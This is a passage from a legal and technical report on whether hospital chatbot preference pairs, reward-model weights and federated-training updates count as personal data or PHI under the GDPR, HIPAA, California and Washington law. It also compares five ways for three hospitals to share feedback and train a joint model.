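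But experts can disagree. The Network for Public Health Law (2020) notes that no uniform standard defines a "very small" risk, so each expert sets the level. In the hypothetical membership test, one expert might approve the weights because most of the test's flags are wrong, while another might refuse because most are right for patients of one heavily represented clinic. Both could defend their findings under the rule.

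The words "anticipated recipient" make this standard narrower than the EDPB's, which can also cover hackers and foreign intelligence agencies. If Hospital A sends its weights to one research institute, the expert assesses what that institute could do, but if the hospital publishes them, the expert has to treat everyone as an anticipated recipient. According to the Network for Public Health Law, some experts put a time limit on their findings because risks change. A time limit is sensible for weights because attacks may improve, but it achieves little once strangers have downloaded the file.

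### What HHS has said about trained models

HHS's clearest statement is in the preamble to *HIPAA Security Rule to Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025), a proposal for stricter security rules. HHS says there that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a regulated organisation maintains for its covered functions. It also warns that generative AI tools have revealed names and personal information from their training data, and that training models on patient data could lead to unlawful disclosures.

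This means a model can contain PHI, but not that every model trained on PHI does. The sentence protects PHI in a prediction model but includes no test for whether a model contains any. HHS does not appear to have said when a model's weights identify a patient.

The statement also comes from the introduction to a proposed rule. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS has moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027. The delay matters less because HHS presented the statement as an explanation of existing law. HHS already expects a hospital's risk analysis to cover how much PHI an AI tool can access, who receives the data and who sees the output. The proposed rule would also require a written inventory of technology, which HHS would expect to include any AI software trained on PHI.

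HHS has since focused on getting hospitals to use AI. It asked for ideas in December 2025 and received more than 7,000 comments. According to The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI*, the industry wanted better coordination between agencies, help with governance, and guidance on which tools work well.

Legal scholars have developed the argument that model weights can be personal data mainly under European law, but some of it also applies to HIPAA. Veale, Binns and Edwards compared vulnerable models to pseudonymised data, and the comparison fits HIPAA's definition of PHI, which covers information that somebody can use to identify a patient even if it doesn't name her. On that argument, a reward model would be PHI if the neighbour could use its scores to confirm P-2291's family history, but not merely because the hospital trained it on PHI.

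Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2018), a hospital or other organisation that has used or disclosed protected health information unlawfully must show that it sent all the required notifications or that the incident was not a breach.

### Training with and without the patient's permission

HIPAA doesn't require a patient's authorisation to use their health information for treatment, payment or "health care operations". Operations include quality assessment and improvement, as long as producing generalisable knowledge isn't the primary purpose. Hospital A can therefore make a good case for training a reward model on identifiable messages to improve its own chatbot. It must still use only the minimum necessary information, which probably doesn't include Marta's name.

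Other uses are more restricted:

- **Research** needs each patient's authorisation or a waiver from an institutional review board or privacy board, unless the hospital uses de-identified data or a limited data set under an agreement with the recipient. A joint project with Hospitals B and C that aims to publish its findings would normally be research.
- **Selling PHI** needs authorisation. If the weights are PHI, this includes licensing the reward model for a fee.
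- **Psychotherapy notes** that a therapist keeps apart from the medical record usually need authorisation even for quality improvement. Messages to a chatbot are not normally such notes.

Hospital A can also disclose identifiable pairs to another covered entity for that entity's own quality improvement, but only if both have or had a relationship with the patient. Hospital B could therefore receive pairs about patients it has also treated, but few of the 4,000 are likely to qualify.

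A contractor has less freedom than the hospital to de-identify PHI. Removing identifiers is itself a use of PHI, so a business associate can do it for its own purposes only if its contract with the hospital allows it. If the contract doesn't mention de-identification, the cloud company that trains Hospital A's model can't keep a de-identified copy of the pairs for its own products. Once a contractor has properly de-identified the pairs, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with them.

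The Privacy Rule lets organisations use PHI to create de-identified information, so a vendor might train its own reward model on the identifiable pairs and argue that the weights are the de-identified result. This argument works only if the contract permits that use and the weights themselves pass Safe Harbor or Expert Determination, and the vendor won't know whether they pass until it has already used the PHI. A vendor that removes the identifiers before training takes much less legal risk.

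### The same question to a consumer chatbot

Suppose P-2291 sends her question about lithium to a general-purpose chatbot on her phone. The company behind it is usually neither a covered entity nor working for one, so HIPAA doesn't cover her message, her thumbs-down or the reward model the company trains on them. Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces HHS's explanation that many organisations use identifiable health information but the statute limits which of them HHS can regulate.

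Her medical records can leave HIPAA's protection in the same way. In November 2026, HHS issued a final rule that, among other changes, cuts the time for answering patients' access requests from 30 days to 15 and supports free transfers to health apps. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that the rule defines a "personal health application" as one that covered entities and business associates don't manage. Hospitals must comply 240 days after publication, around mid-July 2027. If P-2291 then sends her chart to such an app, HIPAA will still protect the hospital's copy but not the app's.

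State law and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, fill part of this gap.

### California and systems that "output" personal information

California nearly named model weights in its privacy statute. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) defines personal information as information that identifies, relates to or could reasonably be linked, "directly or indirectly", with a particular consumer or household. In 2024, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed changes to the Act in AB 1008. The June version of the bill stated that personal information can exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1008 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024).

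A coalition of industry associations replied that weights are mathematical values that contain no personal data, and that companies couldn't carry out access and deletion requests on them. Bauer-Kahan compared a language model to a .zip file and argued that a business could use a model to compress personal information and send it to a buyer. She nevertheless agreed to replace the reference to weights with "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Francis, Do and Gray report in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that the governor signed the bill on 28 September 2024, and they consider the new wording ambiguous.

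The technology trade group CCIA (2024) objected to the change, arguing that an AI system is not a "format" like a video file and that the bill didn't define "AI systems". The second complaint is fair, and it matters for anyone who shares a model, because a complete system may have filters that the weights alone lack.

Staff at the state's privacy agency, by contrast, described the bill as a restatement of existing law and recommended supporting it (Mahoney, 2024, *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*). On that reading, people already had the right to see, correct and delete their personal information in AI systems, and to stop its sale.

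An ordinary reward model probably does not "output" personal information. If somebody enters P-2291's message and two answers, the model returns two scores, such as 3.1 and 1.1. The user supplied all the personal information, and the scores describe the answers. If responding to personal text were enough to make a score count as personal information, a spelling checker's output would count too.

The case for treating a reward model as personal information is stronger when a score reveals something the user didn't already know. A model with a vector for each rater makes predictions about C-17 directly, while the pooled model reveals C-41's view only to someone who knows who judged the lithium questions. The CCPA's definition of personal information covers indirect links to a person and inferences that a business uses to build a profile, so a California regulator could treat both models as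 personal information. No court seems to have decided whether they are.

The law might still cover Hospital A even if producing a score isn't "outputting." The formats listed in AB 1008 are only examples, and the general definition still applies to formats not on the list.

The CCPA would matter to a large for-profit hospital in San Diego mainly because of its clinicians. The statute exempts PHI, which HIPAA covers, but since 2023 it has covered employees. C-17 and C-41, who have no protection under HIPAA, could have rights over their ratings and perhaps over parts of the model. A non-profit hospital would generally be exempt.

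California's test for de-identified data is also closer to Europe's than HIPAA's is. According to Rijo, data passes only if a business cannot reasonably use it to infer anything about a particular consumer. The business must also guard against re-identification, publicly promise not to attempt it, and bind recipients by contract to the same conditions. A hospital that put a reward model's weights online for anyone to download could hardly meet the contract requirement.

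### Washington's health data law and the FTC's breach rule

Washington's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, is aimed at companies that HIPAA doesn't cover. It protects "consumer health data", meaning personal information that can reasonably be linked to a consumer and that identifies their past, present or future health. This includes health information that a company infers from other data, for instance by machine learning. If a shopping chatbot inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant, the Act would cover that inference.

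A company needs consent to collect or use such data beyond what is necessary for the service the person asked for. Training a reward model on P-2291's question about lithium isn't necessary to answer it, so a consumer chatbot company would probably need her separate consent. Marta could also count as a consumer if she lives in Washington, since the Act doesn't require her to have used the product. The Act exempts PHI and excludes people acting in an employment context, so it wouldn't protect Hospital A's clinicians. Individuals can sue under the state's consumer protection law.

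The status of the weights is as uncertain under the Act as under other laws. The Act's reference to inferred data covers a model's conclusion about an identifiable person, but it doesn't establish that the model contains such conclusions before someone queries it.

The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule applies to companies that offer personal health records and are not covered by HIPAA. The FTC amended the rule in 2024 to clarify that it covers many health apps. A personal health record must be technically able to draw information from several sources and be managed mainly for the individual. A chatbot could meet this definition if it combines a user's messages with data from her smartwatch, but it is less likely to if it keeps only a chat log.

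Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, a company can commit a breach by disclosing identifiable health information without the person's authorisation, even if it was not hacked. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023 against GoodRx, a medicine discount service that had shared users' health information with advertising companies. A health app that sent users' chats to an outside labelling firm without their authorisation could therefore have to notify those users and the FTC. Sharing a reward model would trigger the same duty only if the weights contained identifiable health information. The FTC has also used other powers to order companies to delete models built on improperly obtained data.

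### The policy model

The policy model needs its own assessment under HIPAA because it writes text that other patients read. If it repeated P-2291's message to a stranger, the hospital would have disclosed her PHI, whether or not anyone had classified the weights as PHI. If the hospital uses patients' messages as prompts in the last training step, de-identifying them first would remove most of this risk.

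The table compares the results for Hospital A in Lyon and in Ohio. It covers only the hospital's own data, because the language model the hospital started from may contain other people's data.

| What Hospital A holds | GDPR, in Lyon | HIPAA, in Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs with the original messages | Personal data about the patients, the clinicians and Marta, including health data | PHI about the patients, with Marta's details treated as her sister's |
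| The same pairs after Safe Harbor | Still personal data for the hospital, which can match the codes to names | Not PHI, unless the hospital knows that the rest could identify someone |
| Clinicians' choices without text or patient codes | Personal data about the clinicians | Not PHI |
| Weights of the pooled reward model | Personal data if they reveal C-41's view, and otherwise dependent on test results | PHI only if they can identify a patient, with no HHS guidance on how to tell |
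| Weights with a vector for each clinician | Personal data about the clinicians | The same as for the pooled model, because the vectors don't count |
| Policy model trained only on the pooled model's scores | Needs its own test, including for C-41's view | Probably not PHI if tests recover no patient details |
| Policy model trained on patients' messages as prompts | Needs its own test, with a greater risk of repeated text | Possibly PHI, unless the hospital de-identified the messages first |

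## Sharing feedback and training reward models across institutions

Suppose Hospital B has collected 6,000 preference pairs from its own chatbot and Hospital C has collected 2,000. With Hospital A's 12,000, the hospitals would have 20,000 pairs to train a joint reward model. Pooling could improve privacy in one respect. If psychiatrists at all three hospitals judged lithium questions, the joint model would no longer reflect only the opinion of clinician C-41, who judged all of them at Hospital A.

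The hospitals have five ways to do this. They can exchange the raw pairs, exchange pairs with codes in place of names, send each other finished weights, let each other query a scoring service, or train a model together while each keeps its own pairs.

Under the GDPR, the hospitals' roles depend on who makes the decisions, not on where the files are. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to use personal data are joint controllers. They must agree on who handles each duty, such as answering patients' requests, but a patient can still make a request to any of them. The EDPB points out that an organisation can be a joint controller without having access to the data, as the CJEU held in a case about a Facebook fan page. So if the three hospitals choose the model together and agree what it is for, they are probably joint controllers of the training even if no feedback pair leaves its hospital.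 If Hospital A trains a model for itself and later gives Hospital B a copy, each is more likely to be a separate controller for its own use of the model.

### Raw pairs

Hospital A could send its records with the names of patients and clinicians left in. Anyone at Hospital B who opened the file could identify patient P-2291 and clinician C-17, and a neighbour who worked there might recognise Marta. The pairs are personal data for both hospitals, and most are health data, so both hospitals need a legal ground and an exception to the ban on using health data.

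The GDPR also requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need. A reward model learns nothing useful from a patient's surname, so Hospital A would struggle to explain why it had not removed the names first.

In Ohio, Hospital A can send identifiable pairs for research with each patient's authorisation or a waiver from a review board, and for quality improvement if Hospital B has treated the same patients. HIPAA offers two further routes for a joint project:

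- **An organised health care arrangement.** Hospitals that present themselves to the public as a joint arrangement, and assess quality together, can share PHI for their joint operations.
- **A shared contractor.** A business associate that works for several hospitals can combine their PHI to analyse their health care operations, if its contracts allow it. The contractor could train on all 20,000 pairs without showing any hospital another's messages.

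HHS does not appear to have said whether training a reward model counts as such an analysis. It plausibly does if each hospital uses the model to improve its own chatbot, but not if the contractor wants to sell it.

### Pseudonymised pairs

Hospital A could instead replace the names with codes, remove names from the text, and keep the code file. The pairs would remain personal data for Hospital A. Whether they are personal data for Hospital B depends on what Hospital B can find out. Hospital B would struggle to claim that it can't identify anyone, because it may treat some of the same patients and its psychiatrists probably know who handles lithium at Hospital A. A distant research institute could make that claim more easily.

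In its *Provvedimento del 23 settembre 2026*, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, rejected a claim that a much larger dataset was anonymous. It fined IQVIA, a company that analyses health data, €7 million. According to *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026), about 800 family doctors used the same practice software, and an add-on commissioned by IQVIA copied their patients' records into a temporary database. In return, IQVIA paid for the doctors' software subscriptions. One extract went to the doctors' scientific society every six months. IQVIA loaded another copy into its own data warehouse and used it for studies requested by pharmaceutical companies.

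IQVIA replaced each patient's name with a code that stayed the same for years. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the Garante found that this code, combined with details such as year of birth, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location, made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them. IQVIA had said that replacing the names made the data anonymous.

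*Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports why the Garante rejected IQVIA's defences. IQVIA argued that the code was a meaningless string, but the Garante replied that scrambling an identifier doesn't make the record behind it less unique. IQVIA also had an assessment based on k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its attributes with at least k − 1 others. The Garante objected that such an assessment covers only some of the attributes. It also held that the ability to re-identify patients is enough to make the data personal, whether or not the company ever meant to use that ability.

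IQVIA also relied on the Banco Popular judgment, under which pseudonymised data may not be personal data for a recipient that can't identify anyone. The Garante answered that IQVIA was a controller, not just a recipient, from the moment the data left the doctors' computers, because it had chosen the add-on, paid the software vendor and owned the database. IQVIA reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026). It had made a similar argument in France, where the CNIL fined it €5 million in May, as ActuIA's *The CNIL Fines IQVIA €5 Million* reports.

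Neither case involved a trained model, but the Italian reasoning applies easily to preference pairs. Hospital A's codes also stay the same from pair to pair. If Hospital B designed and paid for the software that extracts pairs from Hospital A's chatbot, it couldn't claim to be a recipient that sees only codes.

The more practical warning is that doctors had typed identifying details into free-text fields. The add-on didn't remove them, and IQVIA hadn't checked. The database held direct identifiers for about 3,370 patients, roughly 0.3% of the total. The same rate at Hospital A would expose about 13 of its 4,000 patients, and the true rate could be much higher because preference pairs consist almost entirely of free text.

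The Garante gave IQVIA 120 days to make the processing compliant or to let the doctors anonymise the records themselves under safeguards the Garante specified. Hospital A can similarly clean its pairs and check the result by hand before sharing anything.

### What regulators accepted for Google's clicks

The nearest European case of sharing preference signals concerns web searches. Somebody who skips two search results and clicks the third has expressed a preference, much as a clinician does by choosing answer A over answer B. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law on the largest digital platforms, requires Google to give rival search engines data on what people searched for, saw and clicked, after anonymising the personal data in it.

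In April 2026 the European Commission asked the EDPB to comment on its draft rules for this data. The EDPB's chair, Talus (2026), sent the comments on 5 May. The EDPB wanted the Commission to make clear that risk must be reduced mainly by changing the data itself, and that contracts should deal only with the risk left over. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the EDPB also called the click data "highly unique", asked whether rivals could train AI models on it, and suggested adding noise before any transfer.

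The Commission adopted its final decision on 16 July. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* summarises the main steps:

1. Google removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and similar details, so that nobody can readily tie several searches to one person.
2. It drops searches that contain rare terms or are unusually long. A word that fewer than 50 people have used is too rare, according to Rijo (2026), in *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*.
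3. It makes the remaining details coarser, or drops the search, until each user shares a location, device type and language with at least 1,000 others.
4. Recipients keep the data in a separate environment, promise not to re-identify anyone, and pass an independent audit before they get access and every year afterwards. They may not train general-purpose AI models on it.

The added noise that the EDPB suggested doesn't appear in published accounts of the decision.

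Hospital A could copy some of this, but its dataset is too small for the rest. Its 4,000 patients could form at most four groups of 1,000, and its 60 clinicians couldn't form one. Removing long or unusual messages would also remove much of what makes the pairs useful, since patients with rare problems write unusual messages.

In *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*, Pierre Lison, David Sánchez and Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon criticise the April draft for checking each word separately, because a search made up of common words can still be unique. For example, every word in P-2291's message except "Lindqvist" is ordinary, but the combination is unusual even without that name. The researchers would instead count how many people share the whole combination. The July decision still seems open to this objection, because its groups of 1,000 share a location, device and language but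 not the content of a search.

Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* takes the opposing view. An unusual recipe search may be unique without identifying anyone, but the argument is weaker for a patient's account of her family, because her relatives would recognise it.

The Next Web's *Google’s top differential-privacy scientist tells the EU its data-sharing plan* reports that Google said its own team had re-identified users within two hours from data treated according to the draft. Google has a commercial interest in sharing less, and the Commission says Google's earlier proposal removed between 90% and 100% of unique searches, but that interest doesn't determine whether the attack worked. Google has since appealed, according to *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

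The Brussels lawyer Peter Craddock argues that the EDPB's comments conflict with the stricter draft guidelines it adopted two months later. The two seem closer on contracts than Craddock suggests, because the guidelines also let contracts complement technical measures. The EDPB had a further reason to give contracts weight in its comments, because a binding EU decision imposes them on Google and its rivals, while no such decision backs an agreement between Hospitals A and B. The EDPB also called its comments "highly contextual" and warned that the same measures might not be enough elsewhere.

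Craddock also asks whose data Google must anonymise, which matters more for Marta. Under the DMA, the EDPB and the Commission require anonymity only for the person who typed the search. Anyone named in a search keeps their GDPR rights, and the rivals become controllers of that person's data. So the file is still personal data even after all these steps. A hospital's file would also be personal data if it protected patients equally well but left their relatives recognisable.

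CIPL, a think tank financed largely by companies, argues in *A Single Standard for Anonymisation* (2026) that "anonymised" should mean the same under both laws. The paper's survey of 3,045 people in six EU countries found that half thought someone could probably link anonymised searches back to them, while 16% thought this unlikely.

### A limited data set

Under HIPAA, a limited data set falls between full PHI and de-identified data. To create one, Hospital A removes 16 kinds of direct identifier, such as names, phone numbers and medical record numbers, for patients and their relatives, employers and household members. It can keep dates, towns, five-digit ZIP codes and random codes. It can then give the data to Hospital B for research, public health or health care operations without asking patients for permission.

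Marta's name must be removed from the lithium record, but the date of the message can stay. The porphyria patient's dental surgery and the name of the town can also stay.

Hospital B must sign a data use agreement that sets out what it may do with the pairs and who may see them. The agreement also requires Hospital B to protect the pairs, report any misuse, and not identify or contact anyone. The data remains PHI. This is probably the most convenient route for an American joint project, because the data doesn't have to be fully de-identified as long as the direct identifiers are removed. But the hospital sharing the data still has to find those identifiers in free text.

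In Lyon, the same file under the same agreement would be personal data for Hospital A, and very likely for Hospital B.

### Finished weights

Hospital A could train a reward model on its own pairs and send only the weights. If all three hospitals start from the same public language model and freeze it, Hospital A has to send only its scoring layer. A layer of 4,096 numbers takes up about 16 kilobytes. Hospital B can download the language model from its developer, so Hospital A doesn't pass on any information about unrelated people that the model has memorized. To get one joint model, the hospitals can average their three scoring layers, which is the same as averaging the three models' scores.

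This arrangement protects P-2291 much better than sending her message would, but it does little more to protect C-41, because staff at Hospital B who know who judged the lithium questions can still infer C-41's view from the scores. The weights are then personal data for both hospitals.

Averaging doesn't help if Hospital A sends Hospital B its own layer first, because Hospital B then has Hospital A's unaveraged model. The hospitals would have to let a trusted contractor do the averaging and return only the result.

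Under HIPAA, Hospital A can get an Expert Determination for the weights or de-identify the pairs before training. As a precaution, it could also add the terms of a data use agreement. If the weights later turned out to be PHI but contained no direct identifiers, the hospital could then argue that it had shared a limited data set.

### A scoring service

Hospital A could keep the weights and score prompts and answers sent by Hospital B. Only the scores would leave Hospital A, but Hospital A would receive messages from Hospital B's patients. This transfer is easy to overlook in a plan meant to protect patients.

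If Hospital B used Hospital A's scores for a training run as long as the one in Baldo and colleagues' counselling experiment, it would send Hospital A up to 6,400 patient messages and 102,400 replies. The service could therefore move more patient text between the hospitals than an exchange of pseudonymised pairs would.

Hospital B is the controller of those messages. Hospital A is its processor as long as it only returns scores, and becomes a controller if it keeps the messages to improve its own model. In Ohio, Hospital A would be Hospital B's business associate and would need a contract. Hospital B could reduce the problem by removing identifying details before it sends anything, or by using invented prompts.

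Hospital A could limit what the scores reveal by returning only which of two answers scored higher. That would hide the size of the gap, which a membership test would use, but it wouldn't hide C-41's view, because the order alone shows that the model scores answers telling patients to stop lithium higher. Limiting the number of queries wouldn't help much either, since a few dozen would be enough. The service still has a clear advantage over sending the weights, because Hospital A can correct the model or switch it off.

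### Federated training, step by step

In federated training, the pairs stay where they are and the model travels. For the three hospitals, it would work like this:

1. The hospitals agree on a starting model, and a server sends each of them a copy.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own pairs for a short time, using the usual penalty for disagreeing with the clinicians' choices.
3. Each hospital sends its changed weights, or just the changes, back to the server. This is the update.
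4. The server averages the three results, giving more influence to hospitals with more pairs.
5. The server sends the average back, and the next round starts.

If hospital k has n_k of the N pairs and returns the weights θ_k, the new joint weights are

θ_new = Σ (n_k / N) θ_k

Hospital A has 60% of the pairs, Hospital B 30% and Hospital C 10%. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in Hospital A's copy after one round, 0.20 in Hospital B's and 0.80 in Hospital C's. The joint value is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.44.

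Researchers have tried several versions of federated learning for human feedback. *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (2024) proposes that each user of a language model locally train a "binary selector" instead of a full reward model. The selector only picks the better of two answers, which saves computation. The paper identifies users' differing preferences as a difficulty, and hospitals would face the same one if their guidelines disagreed.

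*FedRLHF* (2024) gave each of five participants about 10,000 reviews, 80% for training and 20% for testing. Training ran for five rounds, with each participant making three passes through its data per round. The average reward rose from about 0.51 to 0.68. This shows that a server can usefully merge what the participants learned. However, the human feedback was simulated and each participant trained a language model on it directly, so the result is weak evidence about 60 clinicians who disagree about medicines.

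A design in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (August 2026) suits Hospital A better. The participants first train a joint reward model over several rounds, and then each fine-tunes its own copy on its own pairs without sending anything further. Hospital A could use C-41's pairs only in this last step, so that C-41's opinion would never leave the hospital. Some designs the paper compares keep several joint models on the server, each for a subset of the participants. With three hospitals, a subset might contain only one, and its joint model would then be trained on that hospital's pairs alone.

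*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) keeps the reward models separate. Each participant trains its own on private data, and together they train a router that sends each input to the most capable model. Each reward model can stay with the participant that trained it, but participants may have to send inputs to one another, which brings back the main problem of the scoring service.

### What an update reveals

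An update can reveal C-41's view of lithium even though it contains no messages. The server knows the weights it sent out, so it can use the update to work out Hospital A's weights after local training. In every round, it therefore holds a complete reward model trained last on Hospital A's pairs. By testing that model on responses about lithium, the server can find C-41's view more easily than in the final joint model, where other psychiatrists' judgments dilute it.

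The mathematics is simple enough to follow if the hospitals train only a scoring layer. Write h for the list of numbers with which the frozen language model summarises a prompt and an answer, and p for the probability that the current model gives to the clinician's actual choice. One pair then pushes the scoring layer in the direction

(1 − p) × (h_chosen − h_rejected)

If a hospital sent an update based on a single pair, the server would receive a scaled version of the difference between the two summaries. The server couldn't read P-2291's message directly from that. But anyone who already had the message and both answers could calculate the difference, compare it with the update, and see from the sign which answer the clinician had chosen. When the update averages 12,000 pairs, each pair contributes very little, so this check is far harder.

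Updates to the whole network can reveal more. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the updates a participant would send. In *DAGER* (2024), Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues recovered whole batches of up to 128 texts almost perfectly from language models. Their method checks, word by word, whether a candidate text is consistent with the update. It requires the number of words and word pieces in the batch to be smaller than the number of dimensions in one of the model's layers, which is typically a few thousand.

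Hospital A can defeat that check by sending one update for all its pairs, which contain perhaps a million words, instead of one for each small batch. Training only the scoring layer also removes the part of the update that the method uses. Nobody seems to have published a reconstruction attack on a federated reward model, so the hospitals would have to test their own set-up.

### What secure aggregation hides

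Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without access to any single one. In the usual method, each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number. One hospital adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so the random numbers cancel in the sum.

Take the weight from the earlier example. The hospitals' contributions to the average are 0.30, 0.06 and 0.08. Suppose that A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 4:

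| Hospital | Contribution | Random numbers | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | + 5 − 2 | 3.30 |
| B | 0.06 | − 5 + 4 | −0.94 |
| C | 0.08 | + 2 − 4 | −1.92 |
| Sum | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |

The server receives the correct average and no other information about any one hospital. Real systems do this for every weight, with much larger random numbers.

This works well for thousands of phones but less well for three hospitals. Hospital B receives the joint value of 0.44 and knows that it contributed 0.06, so A and C must have contributed 0.38 together. If Hospital B divides 0.38 by their combined share of 0.7, it gets 0.54, which is close to Hospital A's true value of 0.50 because A has 12,000 of their 14,000 pairs. If Hospital C also reveals its contribution, Hospital B can calculate Hospital A's value exactly.

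Secure aggregation also doesn't protect the finished model, which all three hospitals receive unencrypted. The server can't inspect individual updates, so it can't easily detect a faulty one. To limit what someone could learn from the sum of the updates, the hospitals would have to add noise for differential privacy, which would make the model somewhat less accurate.

Regulators like federated learning but don't treat it as anonymisation. In a June 2025 *TechDispatch* briefing, the European Data Protection Supervisor welcomed keeping raw data local but warned that updates can leak personal data. The British ICO's 2023 guidance on privacy-enhancing technologies advised organisations to combine federated learning with other protections. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, a company that runs the server on the hospitals' behalf would have to treat Hospital A's updates as personal data if Hospital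 A could identify someone from them, even if the company's staff saw only random-looking numbers.

In Ohio, the server's operator could be a business associate of all three hospitals and combine their updates under the rule for shared contractors. An Expert Determination would have to cover the updates as well as the final model, because the updates leave Hospital A in each round.

### The five arrangements compared

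The table assumes that C-41 judged all of Hospital A's lithium questions and that some staff at Hospital B know this.

| Arrangement | What leaves the building | Who could identify whom | Personal data under the GDPR? | Likely roles | HIPAA route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pairs | Messages, answers, choices and names | Hospital B can identify patients and clinicians, and perhaps relatives | Yes, for both | Joint controllers | Authorisation, waiver, organised arrangement or shared contractor |
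| Pseudonymised pairs | The same text with codes and without names | Hospital B can probably recognise C-41 and some patients | Yes for Hospital A, and very likely for Hospital B | Joint controllers | Limited data set with a data use agreement, or full de-identification |
| Finished weights | A scoring layer or a whole network | Hospital B can infer C-41's view | Yes, for both | Separate controllers, if Hospital A trained the model for itself | Expert Determination, or de-identification before training |
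| Scoring service | Scores from Hospital A, and patients' messages from Hospital B | Hospital A can read about Hospital B's patients, and Hospital B can infer C-41's view | Yes for the messages, and for the weights that Hospital A keeps | Hospital B as controller of its messages, Hospital A as its processor | Business associate contract |
| Federated training | An update in every round | The server can infer C-41's view, unless the hospitals use secure aggregation | Yes for the updates, while the joint model needs its own test | Joint controllers, with the server's operator as processor | Shared contractor, or Expert Determination |

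The best option for these hospitals seems to be federated training of a small scoring layer, with secure aggregation and C-41's pairs held back for local use. Every message stays at its own hospital, and the model depends on several specialists. This option also takes the most work, so three hospitals with 20,000 pairs might reasonably prefer to clean their data well and have one contractor train the model.

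### Bringing the researchers to the data

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since 26 March 2025, will add another route. Researchers and companies will apply to a public body for a permit to use health data for purposes such as research, which includes training algorithms. Approved users will work with the data in a secure processing environment, from which they can't download personal data. They will get anonymised data unless they show that they need pseudonymised data. Patients will be able to opt out.

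Most of these rules apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some types of data, including genetic data and clinical trial data, apply from 26 March 2031. The Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set the technical requirements for the secure environments.

Hospitals A, B and C could then train a reward model in one place without giving each other their pairs. But users may take only non-personal data out of the environment, so they could take out the trained model only if its weights were anonymous. If people outside could learn C-41's view from the weights, the model would have to stay inside, where no chatbot could use it. It is also unclear whether the rules will cover chatbot messages that never enter a patient's record, or the clinicians' choices between answers.

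### Banks

Three banks that wanted a joint reward model would face the same questions under the GDPR, but most of their pairs would not contain health data or other special categories. They would also have to consider bank secrecy in some countries, and competition law, because a bank's judgments about good offers may reveal its commercial strategy, whereas clinicians' judgments about good advice are harmless to a rival hospital. American banks fall under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act instead of HIPAA. The Act generally requires them to let customers opt out before they share non-public personal information with unaffiliated companies, with exceptions for service providers and some other cases. Neither HIPAA's limited data set nor the European Health Data Space would help the banks.

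### If the weights are personal data, and if they aren't

Suppose the three French hospitals have finished their joint model and each has a copy. If the weights are personal data, each hospital needs a legal ground for keeping and using them, and an exception for health data if the weights reveal a patient's medical details. Hospitals B and C would normally have to inform C-41 within a month of receiving the file. A cloud company that hosts the model needs a processor contract. A hospital outside the EU can receive a copy only under the rules on international transfers. If somebody steals the weights, the hospitals may have to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours.

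None of this applies if the weights are anonymous. The hospitals could then license them to a company or send them to a partner in another country without GDPR duties for the file itself. They would still need a legal basis for the original training, and a careful recipient would ask how Hospital A had trained the model.

Whether the weights are PHI has similar but narrower consequences under HIPAA. If they are, an outside host needs a business associate contract, a sale needs patients' authorisation, and a theft may require notifying patients. If they aren't, HIPAA doesn't restrict them.

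Three hospitals that already handle medical records would be familiar with most of these duties, and a joint model is still workable if its weights count as personal data. The hospitals should publish the weights only if they are confident that the model is anonymous for everyone, because they couldn't recall the copies.

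## Deleting a person's feedback from a reward model

Suppose patient P-2291 and clinician C-41 each ask Hospital A, in Lyon, to delete their data. The patient's messages appear in three of the 12,000 preference pairs. The clinician made 200 of the choices between responses, including every one about lithium. Hospital A has already trained a reward model on the pairs, used the reward model's scores to train its chatbot's policy model, and sent Hospital B a coded copy of the pairs.

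### Grounds and exceptions

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, but only on one of six grounds, which the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) lists:

- The controller no longer needs the data.
- The person has withdrawn consent, and the controller has no other legal ground.
- The person has successfully objected.
- The controller processed the data unlawfully.
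- A law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

If Hospital A relied on P-2291's consent, she only has to withdraw it. If it relied on a public task or a legitimate interest, she has to object under Article 21 and give reasons relating to her situation. The hospital must then stop using her data unless it has compelling grounds that override hers. C-41 will usually have to object too, because employers can rarely rely on employees' consent. C-41 has a good reason to object, since colleagues can recognise C-41's disputed view of lithium in the model's scores.

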